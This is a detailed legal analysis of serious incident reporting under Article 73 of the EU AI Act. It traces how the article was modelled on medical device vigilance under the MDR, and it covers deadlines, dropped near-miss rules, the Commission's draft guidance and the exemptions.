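# Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act and its origins in medical device vigilance

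## How does the EU learn that a medical device has harmed someone?

Article 73 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to public authorities. These providers are, roughly, companies that develop AI for uses such as diagnosis, hiring or credit scoring and sell it under their own name. Much of the article's structure matches the older rules under which medical device makers report injuries and malfunctions, so experience with those rules is the closest available evidence of how such a duty works in practice.

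### Selling first, checking afterwards

A medical device in EU law can be a sticking plaster, a wheelchair, a pacemaker, a body scanner or an app. Before selling one, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, which means checking and documenting that the product meets the legal requirements for its type, and then puts the CE mark on it. No licence from a government agency is needed. The main law on devices is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation or MDR. For riskier devices the manufacturer must also bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do such checks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend the device rules, reports that there were 51 notified bodies for the MDR in December 2025. EU law treats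 toys, lifts and machinery in broadly the same way.

Checks before sale can miss rare faults. A clinical trial with 300 patients has about a 3% chance of showing even one case of a fault that affects one patient in 10,000. Faults missed before sale can only be found while people are using the device, so EU law relies heavily on monitoring after sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets the general rules on that monitoring for most manufactured goods other than food and medicines. It lets market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market, demand documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises unannounced, and buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. If a product is liable to compromise health or safety in normal or foreseeable use, the authority must require corrective action. Except in urgent cases, it must first give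 the company at least 10 working days to respond.

Article 19 of that regulation requires the authority to ban the sale of products that present a serious risk, or to have them withdrawn or recalled where nothing else will remove the risk. The authority judges whether a risk is serious by the nature of the hazard and how likely it is to occur. The existence of a safer competing product is not enough on its own. Under Article 20, if the risk or the measure reaches beyond one country, the authority must immediately notify the Commission through RAPEX, a rapid alert system that the Commission now runs under the name Safety Gate. The notice identifies the product, its origin and supply chain, the risk and the action taken. Authorities must also pass on any voluntary measures that companies have reported to them.

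Both articles apply once an authority already knows about the danger, and neither requires a manufacturer to report an injury. Under device law, manufacturers must report serious incidents and corrective actions to authorities, which assess them. This system is called vigilance. Where a product law has such specific rules, they take precedence over the general regulation, as *Market Surveillance Regulation* (2024), a slide presentation from the Commission's internal market department, DG GROW, explains.

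### From a malfunction to a report

The MDR requires every manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system that actively gathers data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as the device is in use. The system collects complaints, repair records and hospital feedback, which the manufacturer sorts using two definitions.

Article 2(64) defines an *incident* as any malfunction of a device on the market or any deterioration in its characteristics or performance. It also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects, and use errors caused by the device's ergonomics. An incident need not have harmed anyone. Under Article 2(65), it becomes a *serious incident* if it directly or indirectly "led, might have led or might lead" to the death of a patient, user or other person, a temporary or permanent serious deterioration in someone's health, or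 a serious public health threat.

The words "might have led" cover near misses. If a nurse notices that an infusion pump is delivering ten times the set dose and stops it before the patient suffers any effect, the manufacturer must still report it as a serious incident. "Might lead" covers faults that have not yet endangered anyone but could. The one exception is that manufacturers need not individually report side-effects that they expected, described clearly in the product information and quantified in the technical file, as long as they track them statistically.

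A report also needs a link between the event and the device, though the bar is low. The manufacturer must report immediately once it has established that the device caused the incident, or that a causal link is "reasonably possible". After a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, suspicion is enough. Article 87 then sets outer limits:

| Event | Latest report | Days run from awareness of |
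|---|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days | the threat |
| Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days | the serious incident |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | the incident |

The time limit starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, so investigating the cause slowly does not extend it. The last row is the one the Commission now wants to change. It covers mostly near misses, plus serious deteriorations that the manufacturer had anticipated, because deaths, unexpected injuries and public health threats fall under the shorter limits.

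A manufacturer may not be able to find out why a device failed within fifteen days, let alone two, so the MDR lets it send an incomplete first report and complete it later. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it by the same deadline. As a result, authorities will receive some reports of events that turn out to be unrelated to the device, but the rule prevents the manufacturer, which has the most to lose from a report, from settling doubtful cases alone.

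### After the report

The manufacturer must investigate the incident without delay and assess the risk. Article 89 requires it to inform the authorities before altering the device, or a sample from the same batch, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Cutting open a failed pacemaker, for example, may destroy the only evidence. The rule doesn't ban destructive testing, but the notice gives the authority a chance to step in first.

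Meanwhile the national authority makes its own evaluation, if possible together with the manufacturer. The MDR lists what it has to weigh:

- causality, and how easily someone could detect the problem
- the probability that it will recur
- how often people use the device, and who they are
- the probability and severity of direct or indirect harm
- the clinical benefit of the device

The authority also judges whether the manufacturer's planned remedy is adequate. It monitors the manufacturer's investigation and can intervene in it or open an independent one. The manufacturer closes the case with a final report of its findings. If similar incidents raise concern in more than one member state, the authorities coordinate their assessments, normally led by the authority in the country where the manufacturer has its registered office. A device that presents an unacceptable risk can be restricted,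 withdrawn or recalled. If neither a member state nor the Commission objects to such a national measure within two months, every other member state must take a corresponding one.

Manufacturers often act before anyone orders them to. A recall or software fix that reduces the risk from devices already sold is a *field safety corrective action*, and the manufacturer must report it before carrying it out, except in urgent cases. This also applies to actions taken outside the EU if the same device is sold in the EU and the reason for the action is not limited to the foreign product. Users receive a field safety notice, which must explain the malfunction "without understating the level of risk" and tell them what to do about it.

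A manufacturer can report only the incidents it knows about, and the people at the bedside usually find out first. Member states must encourage health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents to the authority, which records the reports centrally and informs the manufacturer. If the manufacturer disagrees that an incident was serious, it must explain why in writing, and the authority can overrule it and demand a full report. Importers and distributors must forward complaints to the manufacturer. The MDR itself does not require doctors or hospitals to report anything, but some national laws do, including those of Germany and France.

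### Patterns across many events

Some harms never show up as a serious incident. A glucose sensor that reads slightly wrong causes a small annoyance each time, and the manufacturer can detect a change only by counting the incidents. Article 88 therefore requires *trend reporting*. The manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks.

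To apply this test, the manufacturer needs a baseline. If the sensor's technical documentation gives an expected rate of 2 faulty readings per 1,000 uses over a given period and the actual rate rises to 5, the manufacturer runs the statistical test specified in its surveillance plan. The manufacturer chooses the expected rate, the observation period and the method, so a baseline set too high can hide a real increase. Authorities may make their own assessment of a trend report, but only after the manufacturer has submitted one. Article 88 sets no deadline in days, though the Commission has the power to add one.

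The MDR also provides for two kinds of report that cover groups of events. If an authority agrees, a manufacturer can send *periodic summary reports* instead of individual ones for similar serious incidents with the same device or device type, provided that it has found the root cause or taken corrective action, or that the incidents are common and well documented. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk class must also write *periodic safety update reports*, which include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people use the device. Those figures help in estimating the failure rate, which is far higher if ten implants fail out of 500 than out of 5 million.

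Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, is meant to collect the reports in one place. Article 92 provides for an electronic system that automatically sends each serious incident report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred and gives the public an appropriate level of access. Article 90 requires the Commission and the member states to monitor the data for signals of new risks. Eudamed has run years late, and legislators agreed to introduce it in stages before the whole database was ready, as Citeline's *MDR/IVDR Amending Document Finally Adopted* reported. In November 2025 the Commission confirmed that four of Eudamed's six modules worked, which made their use compulsory from 28 May 2026. These modules cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, but not vigilance. Until the vigilance module becomes compulsory, incident reports go to national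 authorities through national channels, which makes it harder to spot a fault when the reports are spread across countries, such as two in each of ten.

### How the rules came about

In the 1990s the EU regulated devices through directives, chiefly Directive 90/385/EEC on active implants such as pacemakers and Directive 93/42/EEC on most other devices. Each member state wrote its own law to implement them, and reporting practice varied. The Commission tried to make reporting more consistent through non-binding vigilance guidelines, which set deadlines of 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 days for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration and 30 days for everything else. In March 2010 French inspectors, following up reports of ruptures, found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women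 around the world had received PIP implants, and a notified body had certified the company's quality system throughout. The scandal added to the pressure for stricter law. The Commission proposed a regulation in 2012, Parliament and the Council adopted the MDR in April 2017, and it took effect in May 2021. The MDR made the 2-day and 10-day deadlines binding and shortened the 30-day deadline to 15 days.

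### The proposal to go back to 30 days

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to undo that cut. Manufacturers would have 30 days to report serious incidents "not related to public health threats, death or serious deterioration of health". Taken literally, that wording covers only near misses, because those three outcomes define a serious incident. The proposal would also move devices to a different section of the AI Act's annex.

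The Commission lists the change as a reduction of administrative burden. Its evaluation of the MDR found that the law had made devices safer and the system more transparent, but at high and often disproportionate cost, with redundant reporting and duplicated work. The European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts the expected savings from the whole package at €3.3 billion a year. The package would also make safety updates less frequent. After the first year, manufacturers of devices in the two highest risk classes would provide them every two years instead of annually, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. Of the 427 valid responses to its call for evidence, about 61% came from companies and business associations, and one came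 from a consumer organisation.

There is a reasonable case for the longer limit. Nobody has been seriously hurt in these incidents, the duty to report "immediately" once a causal link looks possible would presumably remain, and a report on day 30 may explain what went wrong. But a near miss warns the regulator before anyone is seriously hurt, and a second device with the same fault could injure someone during the extra two weeks.

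Most criticism has been of the package as a whole. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records overall support among member states for the changes to vigilance. It mentions no objection to the 30-day limit in particular, but several governments saw regulatory gaps and were wary of the simplifications' cumulative effect. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, welcomed the reform on condition that it fully safeguards patient safety. Health Commissioner Olivér Várhelyi promised members of Parliament "no compromise on safety", according to EU Reporter's *‘Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety’*.

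Parliament's public health committee has since adopted a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In June, Parliament was aiming for a full vote in early 2027, but it has moved the vote up to December 2026, according to *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) in the Spanish health newspaper Redacción Médica. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text, and the 15-day limit stands until that text takes effect.

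## What did Article 73 take from device law, and what did it leave out?

The AI Act contains the same 15-day limit that the Commission wants to relax for devices, along with much of the wording around it. The Act repeats the MDR's text instead of referring to it, so changing the device deadlines won't change the AI Act's. The table compares Article 73 of the AI Act with Articles 87 and 89 of the MDR.

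| Point | MDR | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturer | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |
| To whom | Authority where the incident occurred | Authority where the incident occurred |
| General causal test | Link established or "reasonably possible" | Link established or "reasonable likelihood of such a link" |
| General limit | 15 days | 15 days |
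| Death | 10 days; suspicion is enough | 10 days; suspicion is enough |
| Serious injury or illness | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 | 15 days |
| Events with a 2-day limit | Serious public health threat | Widespread infringement; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Incomplete first report | Allowed | Allowed |
| Doubt about whether to report | Report anyway | No rule |
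| Altering the evidence | Inform authorities first | Inform authorities first |
| Authority's response | Evaluates the risk and the remedy; no fixed deadline | "Appropriate measures" within seven days |
| Closing the case | Final report of findings | Complete report, if the first was incomplete |

### Where the wording matches and where it shifts

The two laws match most closely in their rule on evidence. Both require the company to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the product "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". The two clauses share 25 consecutive words. Both laws also allow "an initial report that is incomplete" and require the company to investigate "without delay".

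Both laws also require the reporting period to take account of the incident's severity. The more natural reading seems to be that more severe incidents should be reported sooner, since both laws set the shortest limits for the gravest events. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, suggests that a provider could cite severity to justify a later report, but 15 days is the maximum in any case.

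One small change in wording could matter: the MDR accepts a causal link that is "reasonably possible", while the AI Act requires one that is reasonably likely. Suppose that software for ranking emergency calls gives a low priority to a caller who then suffers brain damage, and the provider puts the chance that the ranking made the difference at one in five. The provider would have to report this under the MDR's wording, but under the AI Act's wording it could argue that the link is too weak. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* leans towards the stricter test, because it describes a cause as something without which the harm would probably not have occurred. If the caller had died, the difference in wording would not matter, because both laws require a report of a death on suspicion.

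In the same example, the manufacturer would have 10 days under the MDR to report brain damage it had not anticipated, and suspicion would be enough to trigger the report. The AI Act keeps the 10-day limit for deaths only, so a provider has 15 days to report an injury that leaves someone permanently disabled.

The time limit may also start earlier than under the MDR, where it runs from the manufacturer's awareness of the event. Article 73 starts it when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If awareness by a deployer, such as a bank, started the provider's time limit, the provider could miss the deadline before it had heard of the incident. A more plausible reading is that the words apply when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. The draft guidance doesn't settle the point. Its summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider's awareness, but its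 passage on critical infrastructure starts the 2-day limit when the "provider/deployer" becomes aware.

The AI Act's rule on preserving evidence leaves out the MDR's protection for "a sample of the batch". When software fails, investigators may need the exact version of a model, its settings and its logs rather than a broken part. The draft guidance would therefore count software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files as possible alterations. Article 73 requires providers to inform the authority only before an investigation that alters the system, but the draft would extend this duty to any change that could impair the authority's assessment. That seems to include an urgent patch, so a provider would have to tell the authority before fixing the fault.

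### The parts that came from other laws

Article 73 takes its rules on the authority's response from general product law. Within seven days of receiving the report, the market surveillance authority must take measures under Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, which covers bans, withdrawals and recalls. The MDR sets no such deadline, but it describes in much more detail how the authority should evaluate the incident and follow the manufacturer's investigation. AI authorities can still demand documents and inspect premises under their general powers.

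The seven-day limit for authorities to take appropriate measures is hard to reconcile with Regulation 2019/1020, which normally gives the company at least 10 working days to respond first. An authority can comply with both rules only if the case is urgent or if a lesser step, such as a request for information, counts as an appropriate measure. The draft guidance repeats the seven-day rule without addressing the conflict.

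Article 73 also requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. They must use the rapid alert procedure in Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020, but without its usual limit to cross-border cases.

The term "widespread infringement" comes from consumer law. Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, on cooperation between consumer protection authorities, uses it for two kinds of unlawful conduct. The first harms consumers in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct originated or the trader is based. The second is the same practice by the same trader in at least three member states at the same time. The AI Act keeps this structure and largely replaces "consumers" with "individuals" and "trader" with "provider", "deployer" or "operator".

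Consumer law uses the definition of a widespread infringement to determine when national authorities must coordinate their enforcement. The definition is less well suited to triggering the AI Act's 2-day reporting limit, because a provider must judge within two days whether its conduct was unlawful and whether it affected a shared interest of people in several countries. The definition also includes conduct "likely to harm" such interests, so it would cover some events that have not yet hurt anyone. The draft guidance excludes those events by requiring a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well. The Act's wording supports this reading, because the 2-day limit applies to "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 concerns only serious incidents.

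### What the matching text proves

Article 73 and the device rules share the same 25 words in the same order. Both also move from deadlines to the incomplete first report, the investigation and the evidence rule. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so whoever drafted Article 73 almost certainly worked from device law. The text doesn't show which device law, because the EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, contains nearly the same clauses.

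The legislators did not explain the choice. Recital 155 of the AI Act, which gives the reasons for monitoring and incident reporting, says that providers should learn from experience with their systems, but it does not name the MDR as a model. Article 73's wording shows that drafters copied procedure from device law, but not that anyone had studied whether device vigilance works well or would suit AI.

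The Commission's draft guidance instead names the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which monitors AI incidents worldwide, and seeks to align AI incident reporting with its work "wherever possible". But Karathanasis points out that the OECD based its own working definition of an AI incident partly on the definition of a serious incident then proposed for the AI Act.

### How near misses dropped out

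The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the original proposal, covered near misses. Its Article 3(44) defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The quoted phrase matches the MDR's wording except for the tense of one verb.

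Article 62 of the proposal, the forerunner of Article 73, was much shorter. It had a single 15-day limit and the "reasonable likelihood" test, but not the 2-day and 10-day limits, the incomplete first report, the duty to investigate or the rule on evidence. It also required providers to report malfunctions that breached obligations to protect fundamental rights, but treated these separately from serious incidents. The final law moved those breaches into the definition of a serious incident.

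The two laws therefore became more alike in procedure, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident became less like the MDR's. The Act adopted in 2024 no longer included "might have led or might lead", and its definition covered only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms.

The cut most likely came from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the near-miss wording and would have shortened the reporting limit to 72 hours. In the Council, Slovenia's presidency redrafted the definitions first. The list of main changes at the start of its November 2021 compromise text doesn't mention serious incidents. France's presidency then redrafted articles including Article 62, and the Czech presidency finished the work. The Council's general approach of November 2022 says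 that many of the requirements for high-risk systems had become "less burdensome", but its summary doesn't mention the definition of a serious incident either.

Neither summary gives a reason for dropping near misses. Karathanasis infers that the legislators chose to define a serious incident as a risk that has materialised, and notes that this is in tension with a law otherwise organised around possible harm. That describes the result well but doesn't explain why they wanted it. A reasonable guess is that they wanted to limit the number of reports.

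### What else has no counterpart

Article 73 also omits the MDR's rule that a company must report when in doubt. An AI provider that is unsure whether an incident is reportable can decide that it is not, although an authority may later disagree. The draft guidance fills a small part of this gap. If critical infrastructure has failed and nobody knows after two days whether the damage is irreversible, the provider should send an initial report.

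Article 73 also leaves out trend reporting. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, but not to tell the authorities when minor errors become more frequent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

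Article 73 also doesn't provide for periodic summary reports. This may increase the number of reports, since a provider whose software makes the same serious error 200 times has no agreed way to combine the cases. Article 73 also omits the MDR's exemption for expected side-effects, so a provider can't avoid reporting a death just because its documentation mentioned the risk. The provider might still argue that an error within the system's stated accuracy was neither an incident nor a malfunction. The draft guidance makes that argument harder by giving "misclassifications" as an example of both.

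The AI Act does not create a public incident database. Its EU database is for registering high-risk systems, and incident notices reach the Commission through the rapid alert procedure. The AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, may review the reports, but Article 73 does not require anyone to search the accumulated data for new risks, as the MDR does.

The corrective actions in device law have a partial counterpart in Article 20 of the AI Act. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority.

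An AI provider's report of corrective action under Article 20 differs from a device manufacturer's field safety corrective action report in two ways. The manufacturer normally reports a planned recall or software fix in advance, so the authority can question whether it will work, while the AI provider reports the action it has taken. The manufacturer must also send users a field safety notice, which the authority can normally comment on in draft and the public will eventually be able to read in Eudamed. Article 20 requires only that the provider inform its business partners.

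Article 20 still covers some near misses. If a triage system ranks a dying patient as low priority but hospital staff notice in time to prevent harm, Article 73 does not apply. If the error shows that the system presents a risk, however, the provider must inform the authority. Whether it reports depends on its own judgement of the risk, and Article 20 sets no deadline in days.

### The draft guidance

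Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft almost eight weeks late, on 26 September, together with a draft reporting form. The deadline for comments was 7 November, according to the European Commission's consultation notice (2025). At the end of May 2026, the Commission's page still had only the draft. The draft is unfinished and has dots in square brackets where it should give an example of a reportable incident involving a medical device.

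The draft contains the one open acknowledgement of a debt to device law. Its list of serious health harms carries a footnote saying that it was "inspired by" MDCG 2023-3, a set of questions and answers on vigilance terms from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national device regulators work with the Commission. The list includes:

- life-threatening illness or injury
- temporary or permanent impairment of a body structure or function
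- a new or longer stay in hospital
- medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment
- chronic disease
- foetal distress, foetal death and birth defects

Some of these items reflect their origin in device law. A "clinically relevant increase in the duration of a surgical procedure", for instance, is an odd example of harm from a credit-scoring system. The draft also lists serious psychological disease, which it defines as one that impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. This item is more useful for software that can cause distress without physical contact.

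The Commission took the list of harms but not the approach to near misses that goes with it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) explains that the device guidance tells manufacturers to consider what might have happened without intervention. The Commission could not have imported that advice, because legislators removed such events from the AI Act's definition, and guidance that interprets the law can't restore a duty they took out.

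### When the duty starts

Article 73 belongs to Chapter IX of the AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment kept that date and deferred only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the technical requirements for them and most duties of providers and deployers. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, accordingly dates the reporting duty to August 2026.

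Providers almost certainly don't have to report anything under Article 73 yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the deferred sections. Article 111(2) leads to the same result. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the date of application of Chapter III, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. The reference to "Chapter III" is imprecise, because parts of that chapter already apply, but the amendment's recitals indicate that the relevant dates are those for high-risk systems. The amendment doesn't expressly suspend Article 73, so an authority could still read the law differently.

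The deferral also postpones the partial substitutes, because Article 20 and the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident are both in a deferred section.

The exemption in Article 111(2) will matter long after 2027 because, according to the amendment's recitals, it applies to a type and model of system, not just to individual copies. If a company sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2035 without reporting serious incidents under Article 73. Frequent updates may end the exemption for many AI products, but only if an update significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

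Article 73 no longer covers machinery at all. The amendment moved machinery to the part of Annex I whose products are mostly outside the AI Act. It also obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028, including ones that reflect Article 73. The draft guidance, written before the amendment, still lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers.

The transition worked differently in device law. When the MDR took effect in May 2021, manufacturers could keep selling many devices for years with certificates issued under the old directives, but they had to follow the new vigilance rules for those devices from the first day.

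## What counts as an AI incident, and who must report it to whom?

The MDR's definition of a serious incident concerns only health. Article 3(49) of the AI Act also begins with death and serious harm to a person's health, and then adds:

- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
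- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act doesn't specify how bad the damage must be or define "incident." The European Commission's non-binding draft guidance addresses both. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance the provider stated in its technical documentation.

### How much harm is enough

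Critical infrastructure means any asset, facility, network or system that an essential service needs, such as a power grid or a waterworks. The draft treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. The disruption must also be irreversible, which is harder to show. The draft's examples include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can restore and a substation that would take years to replace. If grid software blacks out a city for two days and the power returns with nothing destroyed, the provider has no infrastructure incident to report. It would still have to report any deaths the blackout caused.

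Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose. The draft says the repair cost or loss of value should exceed 5% of the purchase price, though this amount isn't decisive. The threshold is €1,500 for a car bought for €30,000, and €1 for a €20 lamp. The draft also lists cultural value, permanence of the damage and the effect on people's livelihoods as factors, which should exclude most damage to cheap items like the lamp.

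The draft takes its criteria for environmental harm from the EU directive on environmental crime. They are the original condition of the affected environment, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it can be reversed. The draft sets no numerical threshold for this kind of harm.

The Act attaches the word "serious" to every harm except death and breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft nevertheless makes a rights breach reportable only if it "significantly" interferes with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and does so "on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a different ethnic background. The Commission argues that without a filter, authorities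 would receive reports that call for no action.

A few pages earlier, the draft gives a different impression with its example of indirect harm, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable and that person is refused a loan. A refused loan doesn't injure anyone, disable infrastructure or damage property, so it can only count as a breach of rights, and a single refusal is hardly large-scale. The Commission may have meant only to illustrate the causal link, or may have assumed that the same error would affect many applicants, but a bank can't tell which from the draft.

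A court could well reject the Commission's large-scale test. The Commission has a fair argument that a "serious incident" must be serious, but harm to one person can be serious too. If a biometric system misidentifies a man and he spends a month in prison, the test would exclude that grave interference with his liberty. The Act also has a separate category for widespread infringements, with its own two-day limit, which suggests that an ordinary breach of rights need not be widespread.

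### Indirect harm and user error

The duty to report still applies when a human decision comes between the software's output and the harm. The draft's examples include a doctor who relies on an incorrect analysis of a scan and an employer who considers only the CVs that a biased filter let through. In each case, the provider has to ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system's error.

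The draft covers harm that arises while people use the system as intended, or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

The MDR, by contrast, counts use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features as incidents. The draft quotes that definition in a footnote but doesn't adopt it. Suppose an emergency dispatcher sends an ambulance to the wrong caller because the screen shows urgent and routine calls in nearly the same colour. If a medical device had that flaw, its manufacturer would have to treat the error as an incident. An AI provider could argue that the dispatcher's error was unexpected. The authority could reply that anyone testing the screen would have expected it, but the provider judges first, so the authority may never hear of the case.

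The argument is weaker for over-reliance on AI, because a provider could hardly call that error unexpected. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to trust the output too much.

### What the deployer has to do

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. An authority can therefore hear about an incident from the deployer before the provider has reported it. The deployer's duty to report goes further than the MDR, which leaves it to national law whether hospitals must report.

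If the deployer can't reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer, with the necessary adaptations. The draft treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. A school that writes to a small software company on a Friday evening could therefore become responsible on Saturday evening for filing the formal report, investigating the incident and preserving evidence. Schools can keep logs and stop using the software, but they usually have no access to the model and can't find out why it failed. The draft doesn't specify whether the duties return to the provider if it answers on Monday.

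### Systems that report only breaches of rights

Two exemptions in the European Union's AI Act are meant to prevent double reporting. Article 73(10) covers AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one. Under the AI Act, providers of such AI report only fundamental-rights incidents, to an authority the member state has chosen for this purpose. They report injuries under device law. Article 73(9) also limits reporting to fundamental-rights incidents for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

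Because the MDR covers near misses, the maker of diagnostic software must report an error that a doctor caught in time, but the provider of a hiring or policing system need not report an error caught before it did harm. The device exemption also means that neither law requires the device maker to report serious damage to property or the environment unless it threatens someone's health.

An invented case shows how the two laws apply together. An Irish company sells high-risk software that looks for lung cancer on chest scans. The software misses 5% of tumours in most patients but 15% in patients of South Asian origin. On 1 March 2029 a hospital in Belgium finds that a tumour the software missed in one of these patients has spread. The hospital tells the company the next day. On 18 April the company compares results across its customers in Belgium and discovers the difference in miss rates.

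| Event | Who reports | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital finds the missed tumour on 1 March | Hospital, under Article 26(5) | The company, then any importer or distributor and the AI authority | 2 March |
| Company learns of the injury on 2 March | Company, under the MDR | Belgian device authority | 12 March |
| Company discovers the unequal miss rates on 18 April | Company, under Article 73 | Authority that Belgium has chosen for rights incidents | 3 May |

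The MDR date assumes that the company hadn't anticipated this kind of injury. The first row follows from Article 26(5), which has no exemption for devices. Read literally, the article requires the hospital to tell the AI authority about an injury that the company doesn't have to report there.

The last row is the least certain. The company must decide whether unequal accuracy breaches an obligation intended to protect fundamental rights. The most obvious candidate is Directive 2000/43/EC, which prohibits racial discrimination in areas including healthcare. It covers practices that look neutral but put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are objectively justified. The company may argue that it had a justification, or that the obligation was the hospital's. If the same breach was occurring at hospitals using the software in three member states, it could count as a widespread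 infringement, and the deadline would then be 20 April.

When an incident report concerns fundamental rights, the authority that receives it must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality body. Under the 2026 amendment, these bodies must request the documents created under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the company where necessary. The bodies can still ask the company directly if other laws give them that power.

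### When the operator reports and the supplier doesn't

The draft guidance extends the Article 73(9) exemption to AI used in critical infrastructure: digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. The stated reason is that two directives already require incident reports in these sectors. Directive (EU) 2022/2557, on the resilience of critical entities, requires notice of significant disruptions within 24 hours. The cybersecurity directive NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. According to the draft, the AI Act therefore requires providers of these systems to report only breaches of rights. One example it gives of such a breach is software that cuts power to poorer areas first because it uses a proxy for household income.

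That conclusion doesn't follow from Article 73(9), which applies to systems from "providers that are subject to" equivalent duties. The two directives place their duties mainly on the operator. If a software company sells a load-balancing system to a grid operator, the grid operator has to report the blackout, but the software company usually doesn't. The exemption would apply to a grid operator that developed the system itself. It might also apply to some suppliers that NIS2 covers directly, such as cloud companies, if their duties are equivalent.

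The draft also contradicts itself. An earlier passage treats a severe, irreversible disruption as a serious incident under the AI Act if the provider's AI system caused it and the provider learns that an operator has reported it under NIS2. The later passage would exempt the same provider from reporting it.

The operator reports on its own network and may not know that the fault lies in the software or that nine other grids use the same version. The supplier knows its customers and can compare their logs, so its report would be useful although the operator's already alerts the state quickly and a second one about the same blackout would take time during an emergency. Under the draft's reading, the two-day limit for infrastructure disruptions would also rarely apply, because the systems most likely to cause them would be exempt.

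The draft limits the exemption more carefully for finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial entities to report major IT incidents, and the draft applies the exemption only so far as that law covers them. The exemption fits a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system, because the bank is both the provider and the reporting entity. A software company that sells credit scoring to banks is generally only the provider.

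### Why devices stayed and machinery left

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A must comply with both the AI Act and the product law. The reporting duty in Article 73 does not apply to AI in products under Section B, because the amended Article 2(2) applies only the classification rule, a rule on real-world testing, some final provisions and, under certain conditions, a few provisions on regulatory test environments.

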